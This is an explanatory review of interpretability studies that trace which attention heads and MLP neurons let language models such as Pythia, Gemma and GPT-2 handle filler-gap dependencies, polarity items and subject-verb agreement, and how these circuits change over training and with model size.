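Language models could link a question word to its gap before Transformers became standard. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) found that LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, represent the basic dependency even when other words come between the question word and the gap. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that compute this dependency in Transformers, and tested whether different constructions use the same ones.

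### The sentences

They built minimal pairs for seven filler-gap constructions, the same seven as Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*:

| Construction | With / without a filler | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| embedded question (know) | The man knows who / that the teacher liked | . / her |
| embedded question (wonder) | The boy wondered who / if the doctor admired | . / him |
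| direct question | Then, who did / did the girl choose | ? / them |
| relative clause | The customer who / and the lady sounded like | . / me |
| cleft | It was the man / clear that the boss scared | . / him |
| pseudo-cleft | Who / That the dancer is listening to | is / you |
| topicalization | Actually, the kid the guest / the guest hated | . / them |

A full stop in the relative-clause pair leaves a fragment, and Boguraev and colleagues use "was" as the next word instead. In clefts and topicalizations, the filler is a noun phrase, so a mechanism that serves all seven constructions cannot simply be a response to "who".

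Kumon and Yanaka also tested negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever". According to *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), these words are acceptable only in downward monotone environments, where a claim about a broad category implies the same claim about a narrower one. "No guest ate fruit" implies "No guest ate apples", but "The guest ate fruit" does not imply "The guest ate apples". The rule has exceptions, since questions also license polarity items without being downward monotone. The eight constructions were:

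| Construction | With / without a licensor (next word "any" / "some") |
|---|---|
| conditional | The host will sleep if / while the guest eats |
| negative determiner | No / The patient have liked |
| scope of "only" | Only / Even the boys have |
| quantifier | These are all / some of the students who showed |
| embedded question | The senators wonder whether / know that the man has found |
| direct question | Has the actor / The actor sold |
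| superlative | This is the fastest / fast kid that had liked |
| "only" before a noun | They are the only / upset teachers that makes |

Two of these examples contain agreement errors ("patient have", "teachers that makes"), which may add some noise to the polarity results.

As a control, the models had to complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This also requires information from an earlier word at a similar distance, but the link is factual rather than grammatical. The models were Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, which were trained on the same data in the same order, and Google's Gemma 3 1B and 12B. Each filler-gap construction had 200 test examples, half with a separate template and vocabulary.

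### Activation patching

For the first pair above, activation patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on the source sentence, "The man knows who the teacher liked", and save the output of every component at every position.
2. Run the model on the base sentence, "The man knows that the teacher liked", but replace the output of one component at one position with the saved output.
3. Let the later layers continue from this altered state, and record the probabilities of the full stop and "her".
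4. Repeat this for the other components, positions and sentence pairs.

If the patch makes the full stop more likely, the component's output carried information distinguishing "who" from "that", and later layers used it. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so no other difference between them could explain the change.

Ablation tests whether a model can do without a component, while patching tests whether the component's activity is enough to shift the prediction. Patching is therefore less likely to miss redundant heads, since patching either of two such heads can still partly shift the prediction.

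Kumon and Yanaka score each patch with a version of the log-odds ratio that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts introduced in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for methods of this kind. Let $b$ be the base sentence and $s$ the source, with $y_b$ and $y_s$ as their correct next words. If $p$ is the model's normal probability and $p_{s\to b}$ its probability on the base sentence with a patch from the source, the original measure is

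$$\text{ODDS} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b\mid b)}{p(y_s\mid b)}\cdot\frac{p_{s\to b}(y_s\mid b)}{p_{s\to b}(y_b\mid b)}\right)$$

For example, suppose that after the base sentence the model gives "her" a probability of 0.20 and the full stop 0.02, so "her" is ten times as likely. Patching one head changes the probabilities to 0.08 and 0.04, so "her" is only twice as likely. The score is $\log(10 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) \approx 1.6$. A patch that changes nothing scores $\log(10 \times \tfrac{1}{10}) = 0$. A patch that reverses the prediction, with 0.01 for "her" and 0.50 for the full stop, scores $\log(10 \times 50) \approx 6.2$.

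This measure suits polarity items less well, because "some" is acceptable with or without a licensor and its probability depends on other things. Kumon and Yanaka therefore follow a single word across both sentences:

$$\text{ODDS}' = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b\mid b)}{p(y_b\mid s)}\cdot\frac{p_{b\to s}(y_b\mid s)}{p_{s\to b}(y_b\mid b)}\right)$$

For polarity items, $y_b$ is always "any" or "ever". For filler-gap relations, the test set contains each pair in both orders, so the two formulas give the same total because they combine the same eight probabilities in a different order. This equivalence does not hold for polarity items, so the absolute size of their scores is not directly comparable with that of the filler-gap scores, and the important result is which components score highest.

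### From "who" to the verb in Pythia 1B

Pythia 1B has 16 layers with 8 heads each, both numbered from zero, so head 7.5 is head 5 of layer 7. Patching the whole residual stream at one position shows where information about the filler is at each depth. The score at the verb rises sharply around layer 7, so the information reaches the verb at about that layer.

The heads that most affect the prediction at the verb fit this timing. They are mainly 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, three of the model's 128 heads, and they are the same in all seven constructions. Before these heads act, MLP blocks in the early layers encode the filler's grammatical role at the filler's own position. MLP blocks in the later layers then turn the information that has reached the verb into a prediction. Yao and colleagues divide agreement into the same three steps.

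The capital-city control shows a different pattern, so these three heads do not simply carry information from earlier words in general. Kumon and Yanaka also applied patching to 20 natural sentences with embedded questions from the English Web Treebank, and the same three heads stood out.

All seven constructions have a verb or preposition with no object after it, so the heads might respond to something simpler than a filler, such as whether an object is likely to follow. Boguraev and colleagues tested this by comparing verbs that take an object with verbs that don't ("liked" and "ran"), which produces a similar contrast in the next word without any filler. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the residual stream to patch. Directions learned from filler-gap sentences affected this control much less than they affected other filler-gap constructions. This is good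 evidence that the residual stream represents the filler itself, but it does not identify the heads involved.

Kumon and Yanaka do not report where the three heads attend. The heads could copy the information directly from "who", or from a word in between that has already received it. Arora and colleagues found signs that the same model passes the information through several positions before it reaches the end of longer sentences, such as "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of".

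### Amplifying the three heads

To check whether the three heads matter outside their own test sentences, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by a factor $\alpha$ and measured accuracy on BLiMP. They kept only pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens, because a difference in length can distort the comparison of probabilities.

On BLiMP's filler-gap items, values of $\alpha$ above 1 improved accuracy, or maintained it where it was already near its ceiling. In most of the patterns with room to improve, accuracy rose steadily as $\alpha$ increased from 0.8 to 1.5. But in one pattern, accuracy was higher at 0.8 than with the heads unchanged. Accuracy also improved on subject gaps and long-distance gaps, although the heads had been identified from sentences with object gaps.

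Accuracy also rose beyond filler-gap sentences, on binding (the relation between a reflexive such as "himself" and its antecedent), quantifiers, polarity items and island effects (restrictions on which structures a filler can be moved out of). Subject-verb agreement improved only on items with a distracting noun between subject and verb. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the heads may help process hierarchical structure more generally. If so, the name "filler-gap heads" reflects how they were found but covers only part of what they do.

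The effect on a practical task was small. In a version of Gemma 3 1B trained to follow instructions, amplifying the corresponding heads by 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another without relying on superficial cues. Kumon and Yanaka do not report what happens when they amplify other heads, so part of the gain could come from stronger attention output in general. They also never switched off the three heads, so the experiment shows that the heads help but not how much filler-gap ability the model would keep without them.

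### No common route for polarity items

The eight polarity constructions use similar kinds of components but not the same ones. With a negative determiner ("No patient ..."), some of the important attention is in earlier layers, and the information reaches the last word sooner. For conditionals and superlatives, different attention and MLP blocks score highest at the last word. The routes do overlap. In an earlier Japanese version of the paper (2026), Kumon and Yanaka note that head 7.5, one of the three filler-gap heads, scores higher on superlatives.

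Jumelet and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a two-layer LSTM handled polarity items uniformly, by registering whether the environment was downward monotone. Kumon and Yanaka later found no sign of a single mechanism like this in Pythia 1B, and suggest that licensing combines grammar and meaning differently in each construction.

The test sentences may exaggerate the contrast between polarity constructions and filler-gap relations. Nearly all the filler-gap sentences follow one template, with a filler, "the", a noun and a verb. The polarity sentences vary much more in length and structure, and each construction has its own licensing words, such as "no" or "fastest". Some of the variation between polarity constructions could come from these differences. A fairer comparison would use polarity sentences as uniform as the filler-gap ones.

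### Frequent constructions come first

Kumon and Yanaka repeated the patching on saved copies of the Pythia models from six points in training, between step 1,000 and the final step, 143,000. In Pythia 1B, the residual-stream scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000, but the scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level at step 10,000. In both constructions, scores rose faster in the earlier layers than in the later ones, and the scores for attention heads stabilized sooner than those for the residual stream.

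Kumon and Yanaka attribute the delay to frequency and report that embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in the English Web Treebank. But Boguraev and colleagues count 308 embedded questions, 20 clefts and 6 pseudo-clefts in 16,622 sentences, which makes embedded questions about 51 times as common as pseudo-clefts and 15 times as common as ordinary clefts. The difference in frequency is therefore larger than Kumon and Yanaka report, though neither ratio comes from Pythia's own training data.

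Rare constructions can nearly catch up with common ones, even in a small model. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) studied a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained on about 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child encounters by age 12. They also used distributed alignment search. The log-odds effect for questions grew from about 0.8 after a million tokens to 10.6 after 100 million. The effect for topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children, reached 9.8.

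However, directions learned on one construction worked less well on the other, with effects of 6.2 from questions to topicalization and 7.8 from topicalization to questions. This does not contradict the finding that constructions share heads in Pythia, because Pythia was trained on far more text and the same heads could also carry somewhat different signals for different constructions.

### What changes in larger models

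Kumon and Yanaka found that models with more layers process filler-gap relations in earlier layers. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which both have 32 layers, look alike, although the larger has more than twice as many parameters. At every size, a few attention heads are responsible for these relations, and the filler-gap constructions share those heads. Gemma 3 1B and 12B, with 26 and 48 layers, show the same pattern.

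"Earlier" could mean a lower layer number or a smaller fraction of the model's depth, and the paper does not specify which. The main heads in Pythia 1B are in layers 7 and 9 of 16, roughly halfway up. If the main heads of a 32-layer model were in layer 10, they would be later by number but earlier as a fraction. The plots number the layers without adjusting for depth, but this does not settle which meaning is intended. For Gemma 3 12B, the plot of individual heads stops at layer 24 of 48 "for clarity", which suggests that the important heads are all in the first half. The relative reading is safer because any layer with a lower number in a deeper model is also a smaller fraction of the way up, while the reverse does not hold.

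The similarity between Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B suggests that depth, rather than the number of parameters, matters here. But this is a single comparison, and Pythia 1B differs from the larger two in width and number of heads as well as depth. Differences in grammatical accuracy are unlikely to explain the result, since average accuracy on the 29 grammatical tasks that Arora and colleagues used was 86% for Pythia 1B, 88% for 2.8B and 89% for 6.9B.

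A few attention heads continue to stand out as models grow, and the main change is where in the model they are. This is evidence against larger models relying less on attention heads to link fillers to gaps, or spreading the work thinly over many heads, because either change should lower the scores of individual heads. Boguraev and colleagues likewise found no decline in the effect of patching the residual stream. The average effect at the verb was 9.1 in Pythia 1.4B, 7.7 in 2.8B and 9.2 in 6.9B.

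Kumon and Yanaka's evidence could miss a gradual shift of part of the computation to other attention heads as models grow. They do not calculate how much of the total effect the leading heads account for at each size, and they identify individual heads by number only for Pythia 1B. For the two larger Pythia models, they show results for only two of the seven constructions, embedded questions and pseudo-clefts.

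The finding also seems to conflict with Kimura and colleagues' inference that GPT-2 large handles questions and clefts mainly without attention, but the two studies test different things. Kimura and colleagues compare sentences that begin "Which man did the woman ..." and "Which paper did the woman ...", and measure how strongly the model predicts "visited". Both sentences have a filler, but it is a person in one and a thing in the other. Their experiment therefore traces the filler's meaning, while Kumon and Yanaka's traces whether there is a filler at all, and different heads may carry these two kinds of information. GPT-2 large is also smaller than every model that Kumon and Yanaka tested, so if it did rely less on attention for these relations, the trend would have to reverse in larger models.

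## How models make verbs agree with their subjects

A model needs only the subject's number (singular or plural) to choose between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinets". Because agreement depends on so little information, it is easier to trace than a filler-gap relation, and researchers have worked out in unusual detail how models compute it. The model registers the subject's number, moves that information to the last word before the verb, and favours the matching verb form. Only the second step requires the attention mechanism.

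Very small models show this most clearly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer Transformer with one attention head per layer, which learned agreement from template sentences with up to three attractors. It chose the right verb more than 99% of the time. In three of four training runs, masking only the second layer's attention to the subject cut accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. In the fourth run, the first layer also carried some of the information, and the model failed completely only when both layers were masked. Even a model with two heads can develop a second route, and testing one head would then understate how much the model depends on attention.

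### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues measure how much a group of components matters in two ways, by necessity (the share of the agreement gap that disappears under ablation) and by sufficiency. Their sentences begin with phrases such as "The guard near the doctors", and each has a partner that differs only in the subject's number ("The guards near the doctors"). They used 400 pairs to find components and another 192 items to test them.

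Sufficiency requires the gap for both sentences of a pair. If $b$ is the original sentence and $s$ its partner, with $\ell_b$ and $\ell_s$ as their correct verbs, then

$$G^b = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\ell_b\mid b)}{p(\ell_s\mid b)}\right], \qquad G^s = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\ell_b\mid s)}{p(\ell_s\mid s)}\right]$$

In the fully trained Pythia 1B, $G^b$ is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. $G^s$ is −3.48, because the verb that was right for the original sentence is wrong for its partner.

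When the circuit $C$ that Yao and colleagues found outputs only its average activity, the gap falls to 0.76, which gives a necessity of

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{3.48-0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%$$

The right verb is then only about twice as likely as the wrong one.

Sufficiency uses activation patching to test whether the components can change the model's choice. If $C$ carries all the relevant information, giving it the activity it had on the partner sentence should move the gap from $G^b$ all the way to $G^s$. It moves to −2.29:

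$$\text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G_{C\leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s} = \frac{3.48-(-2.29)}{3.48-(-3.48)} \approx 83\%$$

The model still reads "The guard near the doctors", but it now considers "are" about ten times as likely as "is".

The two measures can disagree, most obviously when components are redundant. A head with a duplicate has a necessity close to zero but can still have some sufficiency. Yao and colleagues therefore rank heads by the lower of the two scores.

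### Finding the neurons

Pythia 1B has 131,072 MLP neurons. One intervention takes a second or two, so testing every neuron at a single word would take between one and a half and three days. Yao and colleagues instead ranked the neurons with relevance patching, or RelP, which scores all of them in about 40 seconds. The score of neuron $n$ is its activation $v_n$ times the gradient of the gap $m$ for that sentence:

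$$\text{RelP}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[v_n(b)\,\frac{\partial m(b,s)}{\partial v_n(b)}\right]$$

The gradient estimates how much the gap would grow if the neuron were slightly more active. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each additional unit would widen the gap by 0.1, its score is 0.2. A positive score means the neuron supports the right verb.

Ordinary gradients can mislead here because a model is not linear, and the slope at one point may not hold all the way down to zero. RelP instead computes the gradient on a simplified copy of the model. It freezes the normalisation's scaling factors, each neuron's response and the attention weights at their values for the current sentence, which makes everything else linear. With the attention weights frozen, a neuron gets credit for information that a head copies from it, but not for directing the head's attention to the right word. RelP could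 therefore miss neurons that mark "guard" as the subject.

RelP only identifies candidate neurons. Yao and colleagues added some neurons they had found by another method, bringing the total to 21, and then dropped three whose removal made almost no difference.

### One head and eighteen neurons

The resulting circuit matches the three steps closely. L13 H7 is head 7 of layer 13, again counting from zero.

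| Step | Components | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Register the number | 10 neurons at the subject, layers 1–12 | Respond to plural nouns |
| Move it | Head L13 H7 | Brings the number to the last word |
| Choose the verb | 8 neurons at the last word, layers 14–15 | 3 favour the right form, 5 oppose it |

The neurons at the subject detect plurals. The most responsive of them has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that aren't nouns. These neurons therefore respond to a singular noun like "guard" much as they do to an adverb like "quickly", and the circuit represents a singular subject mainly by the absence of a plural signal.

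Head L13 H7 accounts for most of the circuit's effect. On its own, it is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient, compared with 78% and 83% for the whole circuit. Nearly all of its effect comes from a single direction among the 256 dimensions of its output, as one would expect of a signal with only two values. Yao and colleagues found this direction with distributed alignment search, and it scores 71% on both measures. The remaining 255 dimensions score −4.5% and −3.3%, so they work very slightly against agreement.

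The five neurons that weaken the model's preference for the right verb are harder to explain. Ablating all of them widens the gap by about 25%. They may keep the model from becoming overconfident, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

The circuit has only 18 neurons. The researchers compared it with a larger set made up of L13 H7 and every neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and in layers 14 and 15 at the last word. This set has about 6,000 times as many neurons but is only slightly more necessary (83%) and sufficient (88%). When they left the circuit alone and gave all the other neurons in the set activity from sentences with the opposite grammatical number, the gap stayed at 3.54.

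The comparison leaves out the MLP block in layer 0, because ablating it at the subject damages the model's predictions far more than ablating a later block. Yao and colleagues suspect that this block builds the number signal and the ten neurons then amplify it, which would make the full mechanism larger than the circuit.

The circuit also works on sentences that weren't used to find it. Its sufficiency is 80% or more for subjects with a relative clause ("The guard that the doctor liked"), for 80 sentences from Wikipedia, and for new subjects and verbs. It drops to 42% when an adverb comes last, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The eight neurons that determine the verb form may respond only after a noun. If so, L13 H7 could still pass on the subject's number, with other neurons using it. Yao and colleagues leave this for later work.

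### What "self-attention" means in this study

Yao and colleagues write that MLP blocks carry agreement information from layer to layer, while self-attention has a negligible effect. In the literature, "self-attention" usually means all attention within a text, and in that sense their statement would contradict their own result for L13 H7.

Their appendix shows that they mean something much narrower. At "guard", every head divides its attention between the earlier words and "guard" itself. The researchers took what the heads copy from "guard" back to "guard" and replaced it with its average, leaving all links between different words intact. The gap fell from 3.48 to 3.43, or 1.5%. This shows that heads contribute little to the first step by copying information from the subject's position back to itself. The experiment doesn't test the second step, in which the grammatical number moves to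 another word.

The appendix also shows that L13 H7 gets the subject's number partly from the preposition. When Yao and colleagues exchanged only what the head takes from one word at a time, the sufficiency was 0.38 for the subject, 0.18 for the preposition, and close to zero for the other words. A preposition such as "near" has no number of its own, so its position can hold the subject's number only if other heads have copied it there.

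This is a relay of the kind described in the third reading of "relies less on attention". The direct link from the last word to the subject accounts for only part of what L13 H7 delivers. The 18-neuron circuit excludes the neurons at the preposition and the heads that supply them.

### The circuit changes after the model has learned agreement

Pythia 1B was 99.0% accurate on these sentences at training step 2,000 of 143,000. It finished at 94.8%, with a slightly larger gap. Its behaviour was nearly stable, even though the components producing it changed a great deal.

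To count the neurons, Yao and colleagues took the top-ranked ones at the subject and found the smallest set that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. They tested sets whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the counts are estimates. The table also gives the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores for the three main heads, as a percentage.

| Training step | Subject neurons | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
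|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4 | 30.7 | below 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

The number of neurons falls steeply until step 18,000 and then fluctuates. Over the same period, the main route moves from two heads in the last layer to one head two layers earlier. The neurons mostly stay the same, with 18 of the 21 at step 18,000 still in the final set, but the head they feed changes. Yao and colleagues established this by exchanging a neuron's activity twice, once normally and once with a given head's input from that position held fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through that head.

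The move to an earlier layer probably lets the MLP blocks do more of the choosing between verb forms, though the model still needs attention to move the subject's number. Pythia runs the heads and the MLP block of each layer in parallel, so no MLP block can use the output of a head in the last layer. L13 H7 has two layers after it, and the eight neurons that choose the verb are in those two layers. The RelP scores fit this explanation. The highest score of any neuron at the last word rises from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training.

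The ten training runs of Pythia 410M confirm the first trend. At step 2,000, they need between 345 and 766 subject neurons. By the end of training, nine of them need between 6 and 58. The tenth needs 255, after a setback late in training that it had not fully recovered from.

Attention in these smaller models doesn't become more concentrated in the same way. The leading head changes by the end in six of the ten runs. The leading head's score falls in eight of them, and the median drops from about 69% to 54%. Pythia 1B moves in the opposite direction, but this is weak evidence that size has an effect. Its final values, 67% for the leading head and 31 neurons, are well inside the range of the ten smaller models, and runs of the same size differ so much that one larger model is not enough to detect a modest trend.

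### One signal for English and Spanish

Google's Gemma 2B has a similar mechanism, and it serves two languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used activation patching on English sentences with a relative clause between the subject and "has" or "have", and on similar Spanish sentences. In both languages, the head with the largest effect at the last word was L13H7. (That it shares its number with the head in Pythia 1B is a coincidence.)

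They then looked at how the head affects the choice of verb. The model multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each possible next word. Since the stream is a sum, a component's direct contribution is its own output $f^c$ multiplied by the columns for the right verb $g$ and the wrong verb $w$:

$$\text{direct effect}(c) = f^c\,W_U[:,g] - f^c\,W_U[:,w]$$

Most of the direct contribution came from MLP blocks that act after the head, especially the one in layer 13. Within that block, neuron 2069 contributed the most. Gemma's neurons can take large positive or negative values, so this neuron can handle both singular and plural subjects. It is positive after a plural subject, promoting "are" and "were", and negative after a singular subject, promoting "is", "was" and "has". It also promotes the matching Spanish forms.

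A single direction links the head to the neuron. The head's outputs for singular and plural subjects separate along their first principal component, which is the direction in which the outputs vary most. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took this direction from the English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. The model then gave singular Spanish subjects plural verbs, and subtracting the direction had the reverse effect. Because the direction came only from English, this is strong evidence that the two languages share the head's signal.

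The evidence for the single neuron is weaker. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured its contribution but did not ablate it, and several later MLP blocks also contribute. The MLP block in layer 17 matters more in Spanish than in English and contains neurons that are not specific to English. The last step therefore depends partly on the language, unlike the second.

Alignment scores can miss the heads that matter most. L13H7 spreads its attention broadly over the context, yet it has a larger effect than L17H4, which focuses on the subject noun. A study that looked for a head whose strongest attention was on the subject would have picked L17H4. Patching also showed that "that" and the relative clause's verb receive information from the subject in the middle layers, so L13H7 may collect the subject's grammatical number from several words that already have a copy.

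Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a head with the same role in Gemma 7B (L22H6) and in a newer model, Gemma 2 2B (L19H3). Comparing Gemma 2B with Gemma 7B, which is in the same family, gives no sign that the larger model spreads the work over many heads. But they do not report whether these heads are necessary or sufficient for agreement, so the leading head's share of the work could still have changed.

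*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers a much wider range of sizes, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 32B, and also describes grammatical number as a single axis, measured at the last word. Attention has already moved the number to that word by then, and the final signal could be the same whether one head moved it or fifty did. The result therefore cannot show whether larger models move the number differently.

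### GPT-2 at five sizes

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) was the first broad comparison of model sizes. It tested five versions of GPT-2, from a compressed model with 6 layers to GPT-2 XL with 48, on six sentence structures. The verb directly follows its subject in two of the structures ("The athlete confuses"), while adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separate them in the other four.

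They first measured how strongly each model prefers the right verb. If $r_{sg}$ is how many times as likely the right form is as the wrong one after a singular subject, and $r_{pl}$ is the same for a plural subject, the total effect of swapping the subject's number is

$$\text{TE} = r_{sg}\cdot r_{pl} - 1$$

An agreement gap of 3.48 in both the singular and the plural, as in Pythia 1B, would correspond to a score of about $32.5 \times 32.5 - 1 \approx 1{,}050$. The GPT-2 models scored between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject was next to the verb.

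The total effect did not grow steadily with size. The two smallest models had the strongest preferences when adverbs came before the verb, and GPT-2 Medium usually had the strongest when an attractor came between the subject and the verb. Larger models still choose the right form more often, since the total effect measures only the strength of the preference. It is also an average of ratios, so a few sentences in which the wrong verb is extremely unlikely can dominate it.

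Finlayson and colleagues then set individual neurons to the values they would have had with the opposite subject, and measured how far the verb preference moved. In each layer, they looked at the 5% of neurons with the largest effects. Two patterns emerged:

- When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects increased all the way to the top layers.
- When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top.

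The paper interprets these patterns as evidence of two distinct mechanisms. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) likewise found that in Pythia 70M, agreement with an adjacent subject shares fewer components with agreement across a phrase or clause.

But much of the difference has a simpler explanation. In "The athlete confuses", the model predicts the verb at "athlete", where the number already is, so the second step isn't needed and neurons there can influence the verb up to the last layer. In "The mother behind the cars approves", the model predicts the verb at "cars", so an attention head has to copy the number there from "mother". After the last such head, nothing at "mother" can affect the verb. If Finlayson and colleagues changed the neurons at the subject, as the drop to zero suggests, the effects in sentences like the second would have to disappear in the top layers even if the model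 used the same neurons for both structures.

XLNet, another language model in the study, fits this explanation. It shows the second pattern even when subject and verb are adjacent. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this to its training, which presents words in many different orders. However, XLNet also predicts each word at that word's own position instead of at the previous one, so the subject's number has to move to the verb's position even when the two words are adjacent.

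A more direct test comes from Pythia 1B, where Yao and colleagues found their circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase. The circuit is still 67% necessary and 78% sufficient when the verb directly follows "The guard", so the two cases evidently share many components. But they don't share all of them. Activity from sentences with a prepositional phrase controls the verb well in the simple sentences (85% sufficiency), while activity from the simple sentences controls it less well in sentences with a prepositional phrase (59%).

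The layer patterns look similar in all sizes of GPT-2, but in larger models the peaks are lower and extend over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues take this to mean that knowledge of agreement is distributed over more neurons. Some of the flattening may come from their averaging over the top 5% of neurons in each layer, which is about 38 neurons in GPT-2 Small and 80 in GPT-2 XL. Averaging over more neurons tends to lower the result. A single neuron is also a smaller part of a larger model. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by adding neurons until the set reaches a fixed share of the effect, but they did not apply the method to a range of model sizes.

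None of these size comparisons includes attention. Finlayson and colleagues tested heads only in GPT-2 Small, where swapping the subject's number had small, inconsistent effects that were close to zero in total. They suggest that these effects may be noise, which seems hard to reconcile with the single head that accounts for two thirds of the gap in Pythia 1B. One possible explanation is that they exchanged only the attention weights, following earlier work on gender bias, while Yao and colleagues exchanged the head's whole output. Changing "key" to "keys" should hardly affect which word a head attends to, but it changes what the head copies from that word.

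### Circuits in Pythia from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits for four tasks as Pythia models trained. One task was verb agreement after phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet". They used a gradient-based method to score every connection between components, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. All the models except the smallest learned agreement to about the same level, so differences between their circuits are unlikely to reflect differences in ability.

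The paper classes agreement as a task that depends mainly on MLP blocks, with little activity in attention heads, and reports that this also holds in Pythia, though it gives no figures for agreement. This finding concerns how many components of each kind take part, so it doesn't show that attention matters little. The circuit in Pythia 1B consists of 18 neurons in nine MLP blocks and only one attention head, yet that head is 67% necessary.

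Larger models tended to have larger agreement circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the number of components. With six sizes of Pythia in this range, that correlation would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The component counts are also averages over all of training, including early checkpoints at which the models could not yet do the task. In their appendix, Tigges and colleagues conclude that several heads take on the same role in larger models. But their example is a different task, in which the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They also tested their best-known result, that the algorithm stays stable over training and is similar across sizes, only on that task, which relies much more on attention than verb agreement does.

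Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, provide clearer numbers for agreement. Their models chose between "is" and "are" after a subject and an attractor of the opposite number. An algorithm removed connections one at a time, starting with those that mattered least, and the remaining circuits kept about 90% or more of each model's accuracy on average. They repeated the search several times for every model. The last column gives the average overlap between repeated searches on the same kind of input, as a share of all the connections that either search selected:

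| Model | Connections in the circuit | Overlap between searches |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 30 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 160M | 99 | 0.71 |
| Pythia 410M | 133 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 1B | 151 | 0.78 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 386 | 0.59 |

The number of heads does not fully explain this growth. Pythia 410M and 1.4B both have 24 layers with 16 heads each, but the 1.4B model's circuit has almost three times as many connections. Pythia 1B has a third as many heads as the 410M model but a slightly larger circuit.

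In Pythia 1.4B, two searches on the same kind of sentence find circuits that share little more than half of their connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues also searched separately with rare and common nouns, and the connections specific to one group worked nearly as well on the others. The larger model seems to have several sets of connections that can do the same job, and the search algorithm seems to keep one or another almost by chance. Finding different circuits in two models therefore does not show that the models handle agreement differently.

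With more routes, the model would depend less on any single head, which is the second reading of "relies less on attention". But for agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues report only combined counts of connections from heads and MLP blocks. The additional routes in Pythia 1.4B could therefore be several heads that each bring the subject's number to the verb, or one head whose signal reaches the prediction through many MLP blocks.

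## How the work divides between attention and MLP blocks

Some studies divide the credit for grammar between attention and MLP blocks as percentages. MLP blocks work on information that attention has delivered, and when one component depends on another, there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit. The percentages are therefore not comparable, so calculating them for each relation in models of several sizes would not reliably show whether attention's share falls.

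### One model, several shares

Suppose a model has one attention head and one MLP block. After "The key to the cabinets", the head copies a "singular" signal of strength $h = 1$ from "key" to "cabinets", where the MLP block takes it as input. The agreement gap $G$ is the log ratio of the probability of "is" to that of "are". The head's output adds $h$ to $G$ and the block adds $m(h) = 3h$, so the gap is $1 + 3 = 4$.

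The head's direct effect is what its own output adds while the block's output stays fixed. Its total effect also includes what the block does with the signal:

$$\text{direct} = G(h, m(h)) - G(0, m(h)) = 4 - 3 = 1$$

$$\text{total} = G(h, m(h)) - G(0, m(0)) = 4 - 0 = 4$$

Nothing comes after the MLP block, so its direct and total effects are both 3. The shares depend on which effect a researcher uses, and on whether the measure is the gap or the probability of "is":

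| Measure | Attention | MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on the gap | 1 (25%) | 3 (75%) |
| Fall in the gap after ablation | 4 (57%) | 3 (43%) |
| Fall in the probability of "is" after ablation | 0.48 (66%) | 0.25 (34%) |

(The last row assumes that "is" and "are" are the only options.) Necessity avoids the problem because the figures aren't shares of a total and don't have to add up to 100%. The head is 100% necessary and the block is 75% necessary.

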